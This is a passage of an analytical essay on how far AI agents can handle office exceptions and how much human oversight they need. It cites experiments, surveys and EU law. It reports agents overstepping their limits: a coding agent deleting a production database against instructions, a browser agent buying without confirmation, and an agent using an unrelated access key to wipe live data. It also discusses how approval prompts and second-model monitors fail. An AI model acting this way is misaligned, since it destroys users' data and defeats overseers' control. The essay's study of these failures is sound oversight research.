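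The result may not apply to offices. In one question, a family earns a dollar more than the limit for welfare benefits, and 79.1% of people approved the benefits. A caseworker may agree but have no authority to grant the benefits, and a model that matched public opinion would be making payments that the law does not allow. The participants were members of the public who would not have to answer to an auditor, and the researchers acknowledge that professionals might stay closer to the rules. They also note that strictness may be preferable where an exception has serious legal consequences.

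The models also had to answer yes or no, which left no room to escalate. GPT-4o's answer about the flour ended with a recommendation to tell the friend about the price. This counts as a refusal in the experiment, but in an office it would be a sensible escalation. The results therefore don't distinguish models that would have closed the case from those that would have asked someone. This matters to the customer with the torn shirt, who would have to complain to get any further if the model closed the case.

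The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest are from the Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 generations. It is unclear how strict current models are, but an office could find out by giving an agent a few dozen old cases in which clerks made exceptions.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In some of the best-known incidents in real use, agents followed rules too loosely, the opposite of what that experiment would lead one to expect. Rabanser and colleagues mention three. A coding assistant from Replit, a software company, deleted a production database (the live data a business runs on) although its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A chatbot run by New York City gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law.

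A plausible explanation for the contrast is that the model in the experiment only had to apply a rule stated in the question, while an agent on a long task may have seen the rule many steps earlier and is working toward a goal that the rule obstructs. Forgotten constraints were also among the main causes of failure in OSWorld 2.0. If this explanation is right, testing an agent's judgment with single questions will not show how it behaves in the middle of a task.

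In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a software company, came across a mismatch in its credentials, the login details a program uses to access a system. It went on to delete production data. A bot with the same problem would have stopped and reported a system exception.

Rabanser and colleagues included login errors among the faults they simulated, and the agents coped well with them. But the test measured how many tasks the agents still completed on average, and an agent can do very well on average while very rarely doing something disastrous. Suppose an agent saves an office $2 on each system exception it settles, but in one case out of 10,000 deletes records that cost $100,000 to rebuild. Over 10,000 cases, the office can expect to save about $20,000 and lose $100,000. It would probably see no sign of the problem in the first few thousand cases.

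For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately. They compare this to aviation, where the US regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, whatever the average performance. On tau-bench, they used a language model to look for four kinds of violation: changes without permission, wrong amounts, failure to check the customer's identity, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the company's policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common were wrong charges and refunds, which would matter especially to an accounts department.

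No one can work out a failure rate from the incidents, because cases where an agent met a similar problem and stopped, asked or solved it without damage are not reported in the news. In the incidents that were reported, the size of the loss depended on what the agent was able to do, such as whether it could delete records in response to a login error.

### What companies let agents do

Companies that use agents seem to have drawn that conclusion. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams, concentrating on 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot. Of the systems whose builders answered the question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

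Errors compound less over short runs. At 95% reliability per step, an agent completes five steps without an error 77% of the time, against 36% for 20 steps. If a person corrects any mistakes after every five steps, the agent doesn't carry them into the next five. Checking takes the person's time, so the office gains less than it would from an agent that could be left alone.

Of the 20 teams, 16 had set the order of the work in advance. One system, which helps doctors get approval from insurers before a treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where automated checks tested its changes before they went further.

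Other teams restricted what the agent could access or change. One agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Many companies gave agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is nearby. Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems.

The insurance system also used a version of the escalation rule. A second language model scored its confidence in each response, and the low-scoring ones went to experts. People also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones, which can reveal silent errors. Even so, the team learned about some mistakes late, when a payment went missing or a patient's approval took too long.

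The survey counted systems rather than cases, so it doesn't show how many exceptions the agents resolved, escalated or got wrong. The sample also favors successful projects, because the researchers looked for agents that had reached real users and heard nothing from teams that had given up. They found many participants through their own professional networks. They collected the answers between April and November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Developers may allow newer models longer runs. The survey is good evidence that in 2025 companies got useful work from agents by keeping them away from open-ended decisions, and that 38% of developers still ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their first priority.

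Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly reversed its decision to replace people in customer service. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time employees. In 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of the service. Klarna kept the assistant but began to recruit people again so that customers could always reach a person.

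In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. In August, it reversed the decision, admitted that it had misjudged the need for the jobs, and apologized to the staff. Their union said that the number of calls had been rising.

Neither case is clear evidence about exceptions. Klarna's figure of two-thirds includes every chat that the assistant handled without a person, so it doesn't distinguish customers whose problems were solved from those who gave up. The unhappy customers may have had unusual problems, or they may have disliked the answers to ordinary ones. The bank misjudged how much work would be left over, which is the same mistake as expecting to save 80% of the labor by automating 80% of the cases. Both decisions were also made when the technology was much weaker than it is now, though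 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents still perform unevenly in AI research.

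## What human oversight stays necessary

Premise 5 of the argument from exceptions is that people must stay in the process. How many are needed, and for how long, depends on what they do. Overseeing an agent may mean granting departures from the rules, supplying facts that no system records, catching errors, answering for outcomes or noticing new kinds of exception. Agents may take over some of this work as they become more skilled. Other parts are needed because the law requires them or because an office cannot collect enough evidence to trust an agent, and a better model does not remove either reason.

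### The jobs people do

However good its judgment, an agent needs permission to depart from a rule, but a manager can often grant that permission in advance, as with the late benefits claims that come with a hospital letter. If the agent excuses 40 such claims a month, the manager can read through the list in an hour and adjust how late a claim may be. Some departures are better left to a person case by case, because people adapt to a fixed limit. Once suppliers learn that the office pays any bill within 15% of the value of what it received, some may start to bill 14% too much.

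Unrecorded facts have to come from whoever knows them, but supplying a fact is different from reviewing the agent's work. If only the caretaker remembers the plumber's second visit, an agent can phone the caretaker as easily as a clerk can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how common this is in programming. In a sample of 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the most frequent reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Of the times the agent stopped by itself, 13% were to clarify a vague request and 12% to ask for a password or other access. Better records would reduce this work more than better reasoning would. For example, nobody would have to ask where the last 20 desks went if the dock scanned every desk at the door.

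A human still has to answer for outcomes, legally and within the institution, even if an agent never makes a mistake. A supplier can sue the company, and the company can dismiss a manager, but neither can usefully punish a language model. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, quotes Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI: "The only accountable entity is the human being."

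The accountable person needs control but does not have to look at every case. The head of accounts already answers for 10,000 payments a month and reads few of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which is met if the system's behavior can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. A clerk who approves 300 answers a day without time to check them does not meet that condition, even if the clerk's name is on every payment.

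Agents also make it less clear which department is responsible for what. In Aquino's example, an employee asks one agent about parental leave, and it explains the policy, works out eligibility, suggests a plan and files the request. If the advice is wrong, the fault could lie with HR, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process, so the company has to decide beforehand who is responsible.

Agents may be better than clerks at noticing new kinds of exception. One agent sees all 2,000 exceptions a month, while each of five clerks sees about 400, so the agent is more likely to spot that a dozen odd invoices come from two suppliers that have merged. But an agent has trouble noticing a fault in its own instructions, because cases handled according to those instructions look normal to it. In Michigan and in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the fault was averaging income, and the people billed had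 to point it out. An office therefore needs a way to learn of faults that does not depend on the agent, such as a phone line or an auditor.

Most people take oversight to mean catching agents' errors, so the need for it should shrink as agents improve. But the office has to know that they have improved before it checks less, and it may never find out whether they handle rare cases better.

### How much a clean record proves

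Suppose an office will let an agent settle a kind of exception alone once it is 95% confident that the error rate is below a target *p*. If the true rate were exactly *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The office wants a run so long that this chance is at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. The same rule of thumb puts the error rate below 3 ÷ *n* after *n* cases without errors.

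| Target error rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 400 cases a month | Time at five cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | under a month | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7.5 months | 50 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | about 6 years | 500 years |

These times are the best case, because a single error raises the requirement for the 0.1% target from 3,000 cases to about 4,700. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. Offices also cannot keep the same model for 50 years. If the provider replaces it every six months, the office sees only 30 cases of the rare kind with each model. Even if the agent handles all 30 correctly, that shows only that its error rate is probably below 10%.

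The sampling argument applies to exceptions that are both rare and expensive to get wrong. Under the escalation rule, a $5 review of a $20 box of pens is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of being wrong exceeds 25%, and about a dozen cases without an error are enough to rule that out. For the $1,800 worth of missing desks, the threshold is about 0.3%, and ruling out a higher error rate takes roughly 1,080 cases without an error, or 18 years at five a month.

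An office can shorten the wait by pooling evidence from similar kinds of cases. If it has 50 rare kinds that each arrive five times a month, it collects 3,000 cases in a year. A vendor with 600 such offices as customers could collect 3,000 cases of a single kind in a month.

Pooling gives an average, which can hide a kind of case that the agent handles badly. Suppose the agent is perfect on 49 of the 50 kinds and wrong 5% of the time on the other one. With 60 cases of that kind a year, the office can expect three errors in 3,000 cases overall, or 0.1%. There is about a 5% chance that no error occurs all year, and the office would then trust the agent with that kind too. Pooling makes sense for cases that would fail for the same reason. A thousand delivery notes from other companies are good evidence that an agent can read delivery notes, but poor evidence about a dock whose staff send furniture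 upstairs without recording it.

The same arithmetic applies to clerks. Nobody has watched a clerk settle 3,000 exceptions of a kind that arrives five times a month, but offices trust experienced staff because of their training and their other work. If clerks get 3% of these cases wrong, the office might reasonably require the agent to do better than 3%. Showing that takes about 100 cases without an error, or 20 months. The office still has reason to hold an agent to a stricter standard, because five clerks tend to make different mistakes, whereas an agent may repeat one mistake in every similar case, as may its copies in other offices.

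### How well people catch errors

These figures also assume that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half, the office needs 6,000 apparently clean cases instead of 3,000 to reach the 0.1% target.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) how designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator also has to take over when the machine fails, using skills that have faded because the machine normally does the work.

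Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, draws on her account. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they depend on abilities people do not reliably have. He argues that the policies also do harm by creating a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employee overseeing the algorithm. Green would instead require an agency to justify its use of the algorithm, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

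This institutional oversight can also fail. The US General Services Administration (GSA) had rules for monitoring its bots, which can perform thousands of actions so quickly that errors are hard to spot before they do serious damage. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program*, the program did not follow these rules, and its managers responded by removing or changing them.

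Experiments support much of Green's pessimism. In a 2019 study that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses, Green and Yiling Chen gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial and asked them to predict what each defendant would do if released. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score, but they still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone.

Effort and attitude also affect how closely people check AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Office software creates the first condition if it lets a clerk accept an answer with one click but requires a written reason to reject it.

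An agent's work is harder to review than a single suggestion because the reviewer has to follow a long series of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. With the existing display, which listed and summarized the agent's steps, participants missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

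People can also trust software too little. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, cites work showing that people who overestimate their own skill ignore good advice. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to an accounts department. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most studies use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their actual work.

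There is less direct evidence on loss of skill. In an unpublished 2025 IBM survey that Aquino cites, 60% of executives expected generative AI to erode decision-making skills and 51% expected it to weaken critical thinking, but the survey did not measure either effect. Skill loss is still plausible. If an agent settled the 1,600 easiest of the office's 2,000 monthly exceptions, new clerks would handle only the hardest 400 without having practiced on the easy ones.

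One remedy is to have clerks settle some cases before they see the agent's answer. Fifty a month would take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each. The clerks would stay in practice, and the office could estimate the agent's error rate from decisions that the agent's answers had not influenced.

### What users of coding agents approve

Programmers were among the first to supervise agents all day. The coding agent Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the program to stop asking about a type of command.

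To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A second model that reviewed the same commands blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed six that the testers had refused.

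Anthropic sells the product and published the test to justify a change in its default settings. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, so a developer looking after a company's live database might read more carefully. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan covers a whole job, and the user is likely to have an opinion about it. In the invoice office, asking a clerk to approve a plan would work better than asking for approval of every click. The clerk could disagree with a plan such as "pay for 80 desks and hold the other 20, because the delivery note mentions a second truck."

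Experienced users move away from step-by-step approval. In Anthropic's earlier study, new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. The data cannot show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

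Monitoring helps only if there is time to step in. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live data in nine seconds, despite explicit safety rules from its owner. According to Aquino, the agent had found an access key in a file unrelated to its task, and the key let it delete data without a confirmation step. A person could have prevented the loss only by requiring approval before the deletion or by keeping the key out of the agent's reach.

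Irreversible actions are rare enough for a person to approve. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its programming interface, and Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. In the invoice office, an agent can read a delivery note or search the mailbox without approval, but changing a supplier's bank details needs a person's approval because money sent to a fraudster's account may never come back.

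### Ways to divide the checking

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three positions for a person: in the loop, approving each decision; on the loop, monitoring and stepping in on exceptions; and over the loop, setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. An office can also put a second model between the agent and the person.

Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers and 20 are wrong. An error costs $500 and a review costs $5. The agent escalates its 100 lowest-confidence answers for review, and 12 of them are wrong. A second model picks a different 100, and 16 of those are wrong. The table gives the total cost of errors and reviews, excluding the small cost of running the second model.

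| Arrangement | Reviewer catches 90% of errors | Reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| A person approves every answer | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| A person reviews a random 100 | $9,600 | $10,200 |
| A person reviews the 100 the agent escalates | $5,100 | $8,700 |
| A person reviews the 100 the second model picks | $3,300 | $8,100 |

Having an inattentive reviewer approve every answer costs more than having no review. Somebody who reads 100 doubtful answers probably catches a larger share of the errors than somebody who reads 1,000 answers that are nearly all correct, so the realistic comparison may be $12,000 for approving every answer against $5,100 for handling escalations.

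A random sample catches only one or two errors itself, but it can show how many errors the agent and the second model both miss. Approving every answer could show that too, but it takes ten times as many reviews. Two errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so the office has to keep sampling for months before the estimate is useful.

The second model's ranking depends entirely on the assumption that it finds 16 errors and the agent finds 12. Anthropic's second model caught 89% of dangerous commands, which is encouraging, but the danger was visible in the text of those commands. A second model that reads the same delivery note as the first still has no information about whether the desks are upstairs. Models can also judge each other leniently. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted more than twice as many projects as people did.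 Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that a second model is a better check than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that Anthropic's still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Whichever arrangement an office chooses, it should test its reviewers as well as its agent. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that a log of accepted and rejected answers doesn't show whether an approval was careful or a rubber stamp. The office could do what Anthropic did and slip 20 answers it knows are wrong into each month's reviews. If the clerks catch only four of them, the reviews add little.

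### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally count as such a decision, but paying a company's invoice would not.

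Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. An online lender that qualified for one of these two exceptions could therefore let an agent decide every application and keep staff for the applicants who object. The amount of human work would depend on how many people complain, which can be very few even when errors are common.

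The word "solely" leaves a loophole. Green considers such restrictions superficial, since an agency can add an official who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

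The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early draft by the member states had dropped the idea. The member states announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing text still applies.

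The EU's AI Act also requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in decisions about public benefits, credit and hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. The article requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two people must do so, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

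None of this is binding yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which cover most office work of this kind, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it eased some related duties. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee a particular level of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can also limit several requirements, including Article 14, for products that other EU laws already make equally safe.

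Article 14's treatment of automation bias has a weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers, although the bias also comes from the system's design and the setting where people use it. A provider can warn a benefits office that its staff may trust the software too much, but the office decides whether each official has two minutes or 20 for a claim. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results also suggest that clearer information may not make people more accurate. The technical standard that should explain how to comply was still in development in December 2025, according to guidance from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI regulator.

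European law gives people a lasting role in decisions about individuals, but it seldom requires them to approve each decision. Companies decide how much people check invoices.

### What companies plan

Companies appear to have become more cautious in 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat that asked whether organizations let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests, without human review, or were preparing to allow this within a year. Among organizations that use autonomous agents, the share answering yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The August figure combines 32% that already allowed it for some low-risk agents or changes and 24% that were working toward it. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose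 from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organizations with autonomous agents. Even in a random sample of that size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. These samples were not random, because VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose to take part. The July and August groups were also different people, and the August group included more executives with the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). That shift does not explain the fall, because the share among those executives dropped even more, from 88% to 61%. Still, a change of this size within a month is probably partly due to who happened to answer.

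The question was about software and system changes, which are riskier than most invoices, and it measured what companies were willing to allow, not what would have been safe. Another result fits the sampling argument. Of the organizations that test agents before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. The 61% is not a failure rate, because it counts a company that released 50 features even if only one of them failed.

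The survey also asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year. Human review was the most common answer in both July (31%) and August (30%), so the new caution had not yet affected budgets.

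## Whether the RPA record predicts the pace of agents

The second half of premise 5 is that agents will take over exceptions slowly. The evidence offered for this is the history of RPA. Offices could get a bot working in weeks, but years later people still handled most of the unusual cases. That history is a good guide to agents only if whatever slowed the bots would also slow agents.

### The inference from RPA to agents

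The inference has four steps.

1. RPA took over less office work than companies expected.
2. The causes lay largely in the offices: exceptions nobody had documented, savings nobody measured, and processes split among departments.
3. Agents will work in the same offices.
4. Agents will therefore also take over less work than companies expect, and take longer to do it.

Step 1 has good support. At the global bank McKinsey described, and at HUD and the IRS, automation delivered far less than managers had forecast.

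Step 2 is harder to establish. The federal auditors mostly found poor management and little sign of trouble from exceptions. This weakens the claim that exceptions held RPA back, but it makes RPA a better guide to the pace of agents. An agent that can read odd invoices might succeed where a bot failed because it could not read them. But better reading would not help if the bot failed because managers never found out whether anyone was using it. The more of RPA's shortfall came from poor management, the more shortfall one should expect in the same managers' agent projects.

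### Conditions that have not changed

Measurement still seems weak, as it was at HUD, and an office that doesn't know what its agent costs cannot tell whether to give it more work. In a survey by Gartner, a business research company, roughly 11% of organizations did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. Only 22% had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

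Undocumented exceptions also remain a limit on agents. Unlike an RPA bot, an agent can ask for a missing fact, but somebody still has to know the answer.

Processes are also still fragmented, though this may matter less for agents than it did for bots. When four departments split the requests to change suppliers' bank details, each had too few to justify a bot. An agent with the costs assumed earlier would pay for itself in all four. The office would still have to get the agent access to four sets of records, and each department head could object.

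### What is different about agents

An agent avoids much of RPA's cost because nobody has to program a branch for each kind of case. At the professional-services firm that abandoned its automation, an agent could have read each customer's requirements in ordinary English. Someone would have had to write them down first, but that takes much less time than programming them.

Agents also improve without the office reprogramming them. A bot does the same thing in its third year as in its first unless a developer edits its script, and developers rarely have time to do that for a kind of case that turns up five times a month. A new model can improve an agent's handling of all 83 kinds of exception at once, although the office has to test it first.

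An agent can also keep a record of how people settled earlier exceptions. When a clerk releases the swab-kit invoice, the agent could save the supplier's name, the reason for the hold and the clerk's explanation. It could then find that note when the supplier bills again six months later, even if the clerk has left. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can codify local knowledge that used to be tacit, and that this changes who should control decisions. But the notes would preserve mistakes too. If a clerk once guessed that missing desks were upstairs, an agent might treat the guess as a precedent.

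RPA's costs are therefore a poor guide to agents, but its management problems are probably a good one.

### Bundled tasks and authority

Some economists expect people to keep much of this work for reasons that have little to do with RPA. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), whose book *Messy Jobs* develops the idea, model a job as a bundle of two tasks. AI can help a person with one of the tasks, or do it alone and leave the other to the person. If the tasks are easy to separate (a weak bundle), AI takes over one and the person's job shrinks. If they are hard to separate (a strong bundle), AI improves the work but the person keeps the whole job.

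*The task is not the job*, an essay in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, uses travel agents as an example. Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of their job, and employment at US travel agencies is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who stayed moved to more expensive trips, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

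Strong bundles often involve work that nobody can sort in advance. Wu visited a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used its own specialized model for two years. The company still needed people to notice what customers were not saying and to prevent conversations that could end up on social media. A senior manager said that switching between the AI and a person would cost too much.

Catching up on a call has to take quite a long time to protect the whole job. Suppose the routine part of a call takes a person 4 minutes, and 30% of calls turn delicate. An agent that takes every call and passes on the delicate ones saves the person 4 minutes per call. The person loses that saving only if catching up takes more than about 13 minutes per delicate call (4 ÷ 0.3). If 80% of calls turned delicate, the threshold would be 5 minutes. Bundling therefore protects a job more when most cases become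 unusual than when one invoice in five does. The calculation leaves out customers who hang up when a machine answers.

Authority may be a more durable obstacle. Garicano's example is an electrician and a plumber who both need the same wall on the same day, a conflict their contracts do not cover. Someone has to decide who waits, and people accept the decision partly because they can hold that person responsible. People may also hide what they know, because sharing it would weaken their bargaining position. Better records would not solve this. For example, a salesperson who wants a factory to start on an incomplete order has a reason to mislead an agent about how firm the order is.

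These arguments hold better for some office jobs than for others. Garicano counts bookkeeping clerks' jobs among the weak bundles. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of these clerks to fall by 6% over the decade to 2034, and the number of accountants and auditors, who interpret tax law and sign audits, to grow by 5%. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk, adds that falling coordination costs could break up strong bundles as well. An agent that passes on a case with the order, the delivery note and a list of whom it has already called would reduce those costs. Garicano also told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that companies could automate many knowledge tasks even if the technology stopped improving tomorrow.

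### The speed of organizational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organizational change will determine how quickly it has effects. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

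AT&T fits this view, since it replaced its last local operators 89 years after the invention of the automatic switch. An office that wants to use agents fully may have to change job descriptions, pay and reporting lines at the same time. Coy points out in *May Your Job Be Messy* that a company cannot test such changes separately. But AT&T also had to install switches in every exchange, whereas an office can rent an agent immediately. The 89 years are therefore probably a poor guide to how long agents will take.

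The limit set by slow organizations can also change. Kapoor and colleagues start from bottlenecks and ask how to remove them. At the bank that Autor and colleagues studied, reorganizing the exceptions department saved more labor than the new technology did. A company under pressure to save money could reorganize around agents much faster than AT&T did.

Kapoor and colleagues also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents wrote. Exceptions include both kinds of task. An agent that corrects a mistyped order number can check that the order exists, but nobody can look up whether 25 days in hospital excuse a late claim.

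### Forecasts of faster progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the technology itself to change much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that before 2028, or within about 14 months, there will be AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

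Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, they calculated that AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in the most aggressive of their models, such a speedup had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They wrote the update quickly and acknowledge that it may contain modeling errors.

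Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at about 75%. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 months.

Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd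 had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

Todd also found that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI can therefore improve quickly while offices are slow to change how they use it, at least over 18 months. It is harder to predict whether this would hold for longer, because companies have more reason to reorganize as agents get better.

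If Lifland and colleagues are right, premise 4 will soon be false as far as skill is concerned. The prediction of a slow takeover would then depend on missing facts, on authority and on how long people take to trust the agents.

### Gartner's predictions of cancelled projects

People who expect agents to repeat RPA's history can cite several Gartner predictions, including one from June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls (Gartner, 2025). The only survey data in the announcement come from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people at a webinar, of whom 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agents and 42% said it had invested conservatively. The poll did not measure cancellations, so the 40% figure is the analysts' judgment. EY's claim that 30 to 50% of RPA projects fail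 was at least about projects the firm said it had seen.

Agents could also take over work quickly despite cancelled projects, since a company that tries ten agents can cancel four and expand the other six. The same announcement predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on agent software would rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $376.3 billion in 2027.

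Some of the cancelled projects may not involve agents. In 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents had real ones. Many vendors had relabelled existing products, including RPA, as agents. When a company cancels a project that uses one of these products, the project still counts as a failed agent project.

Also in May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents after incidents exposed gaps in their controls. The announcement gives no data for this figure either. The figure counts companies, so a company that demotes one agent out of 50 is included.

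A demoted agent can still save a lot of work. Gartner distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the first level, an agent in the invoice office could only read and summarize the delivery note. At the second, it could draft a correction for a clerk to enter. At the third, it could enter the correction itself once a clerk approved it. At the fourth, it would settle the case alone while clerks reviewed the logs. An agent demoted from the fourth level to the third would still enter corrections, but a clerk would have to spend time checking and approving them first.

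Few companies were close to using fully autonomous agents in 2025. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people who run business software at organizations with at least 250 employees. Of these, 75% were piloting or using some kind of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones.

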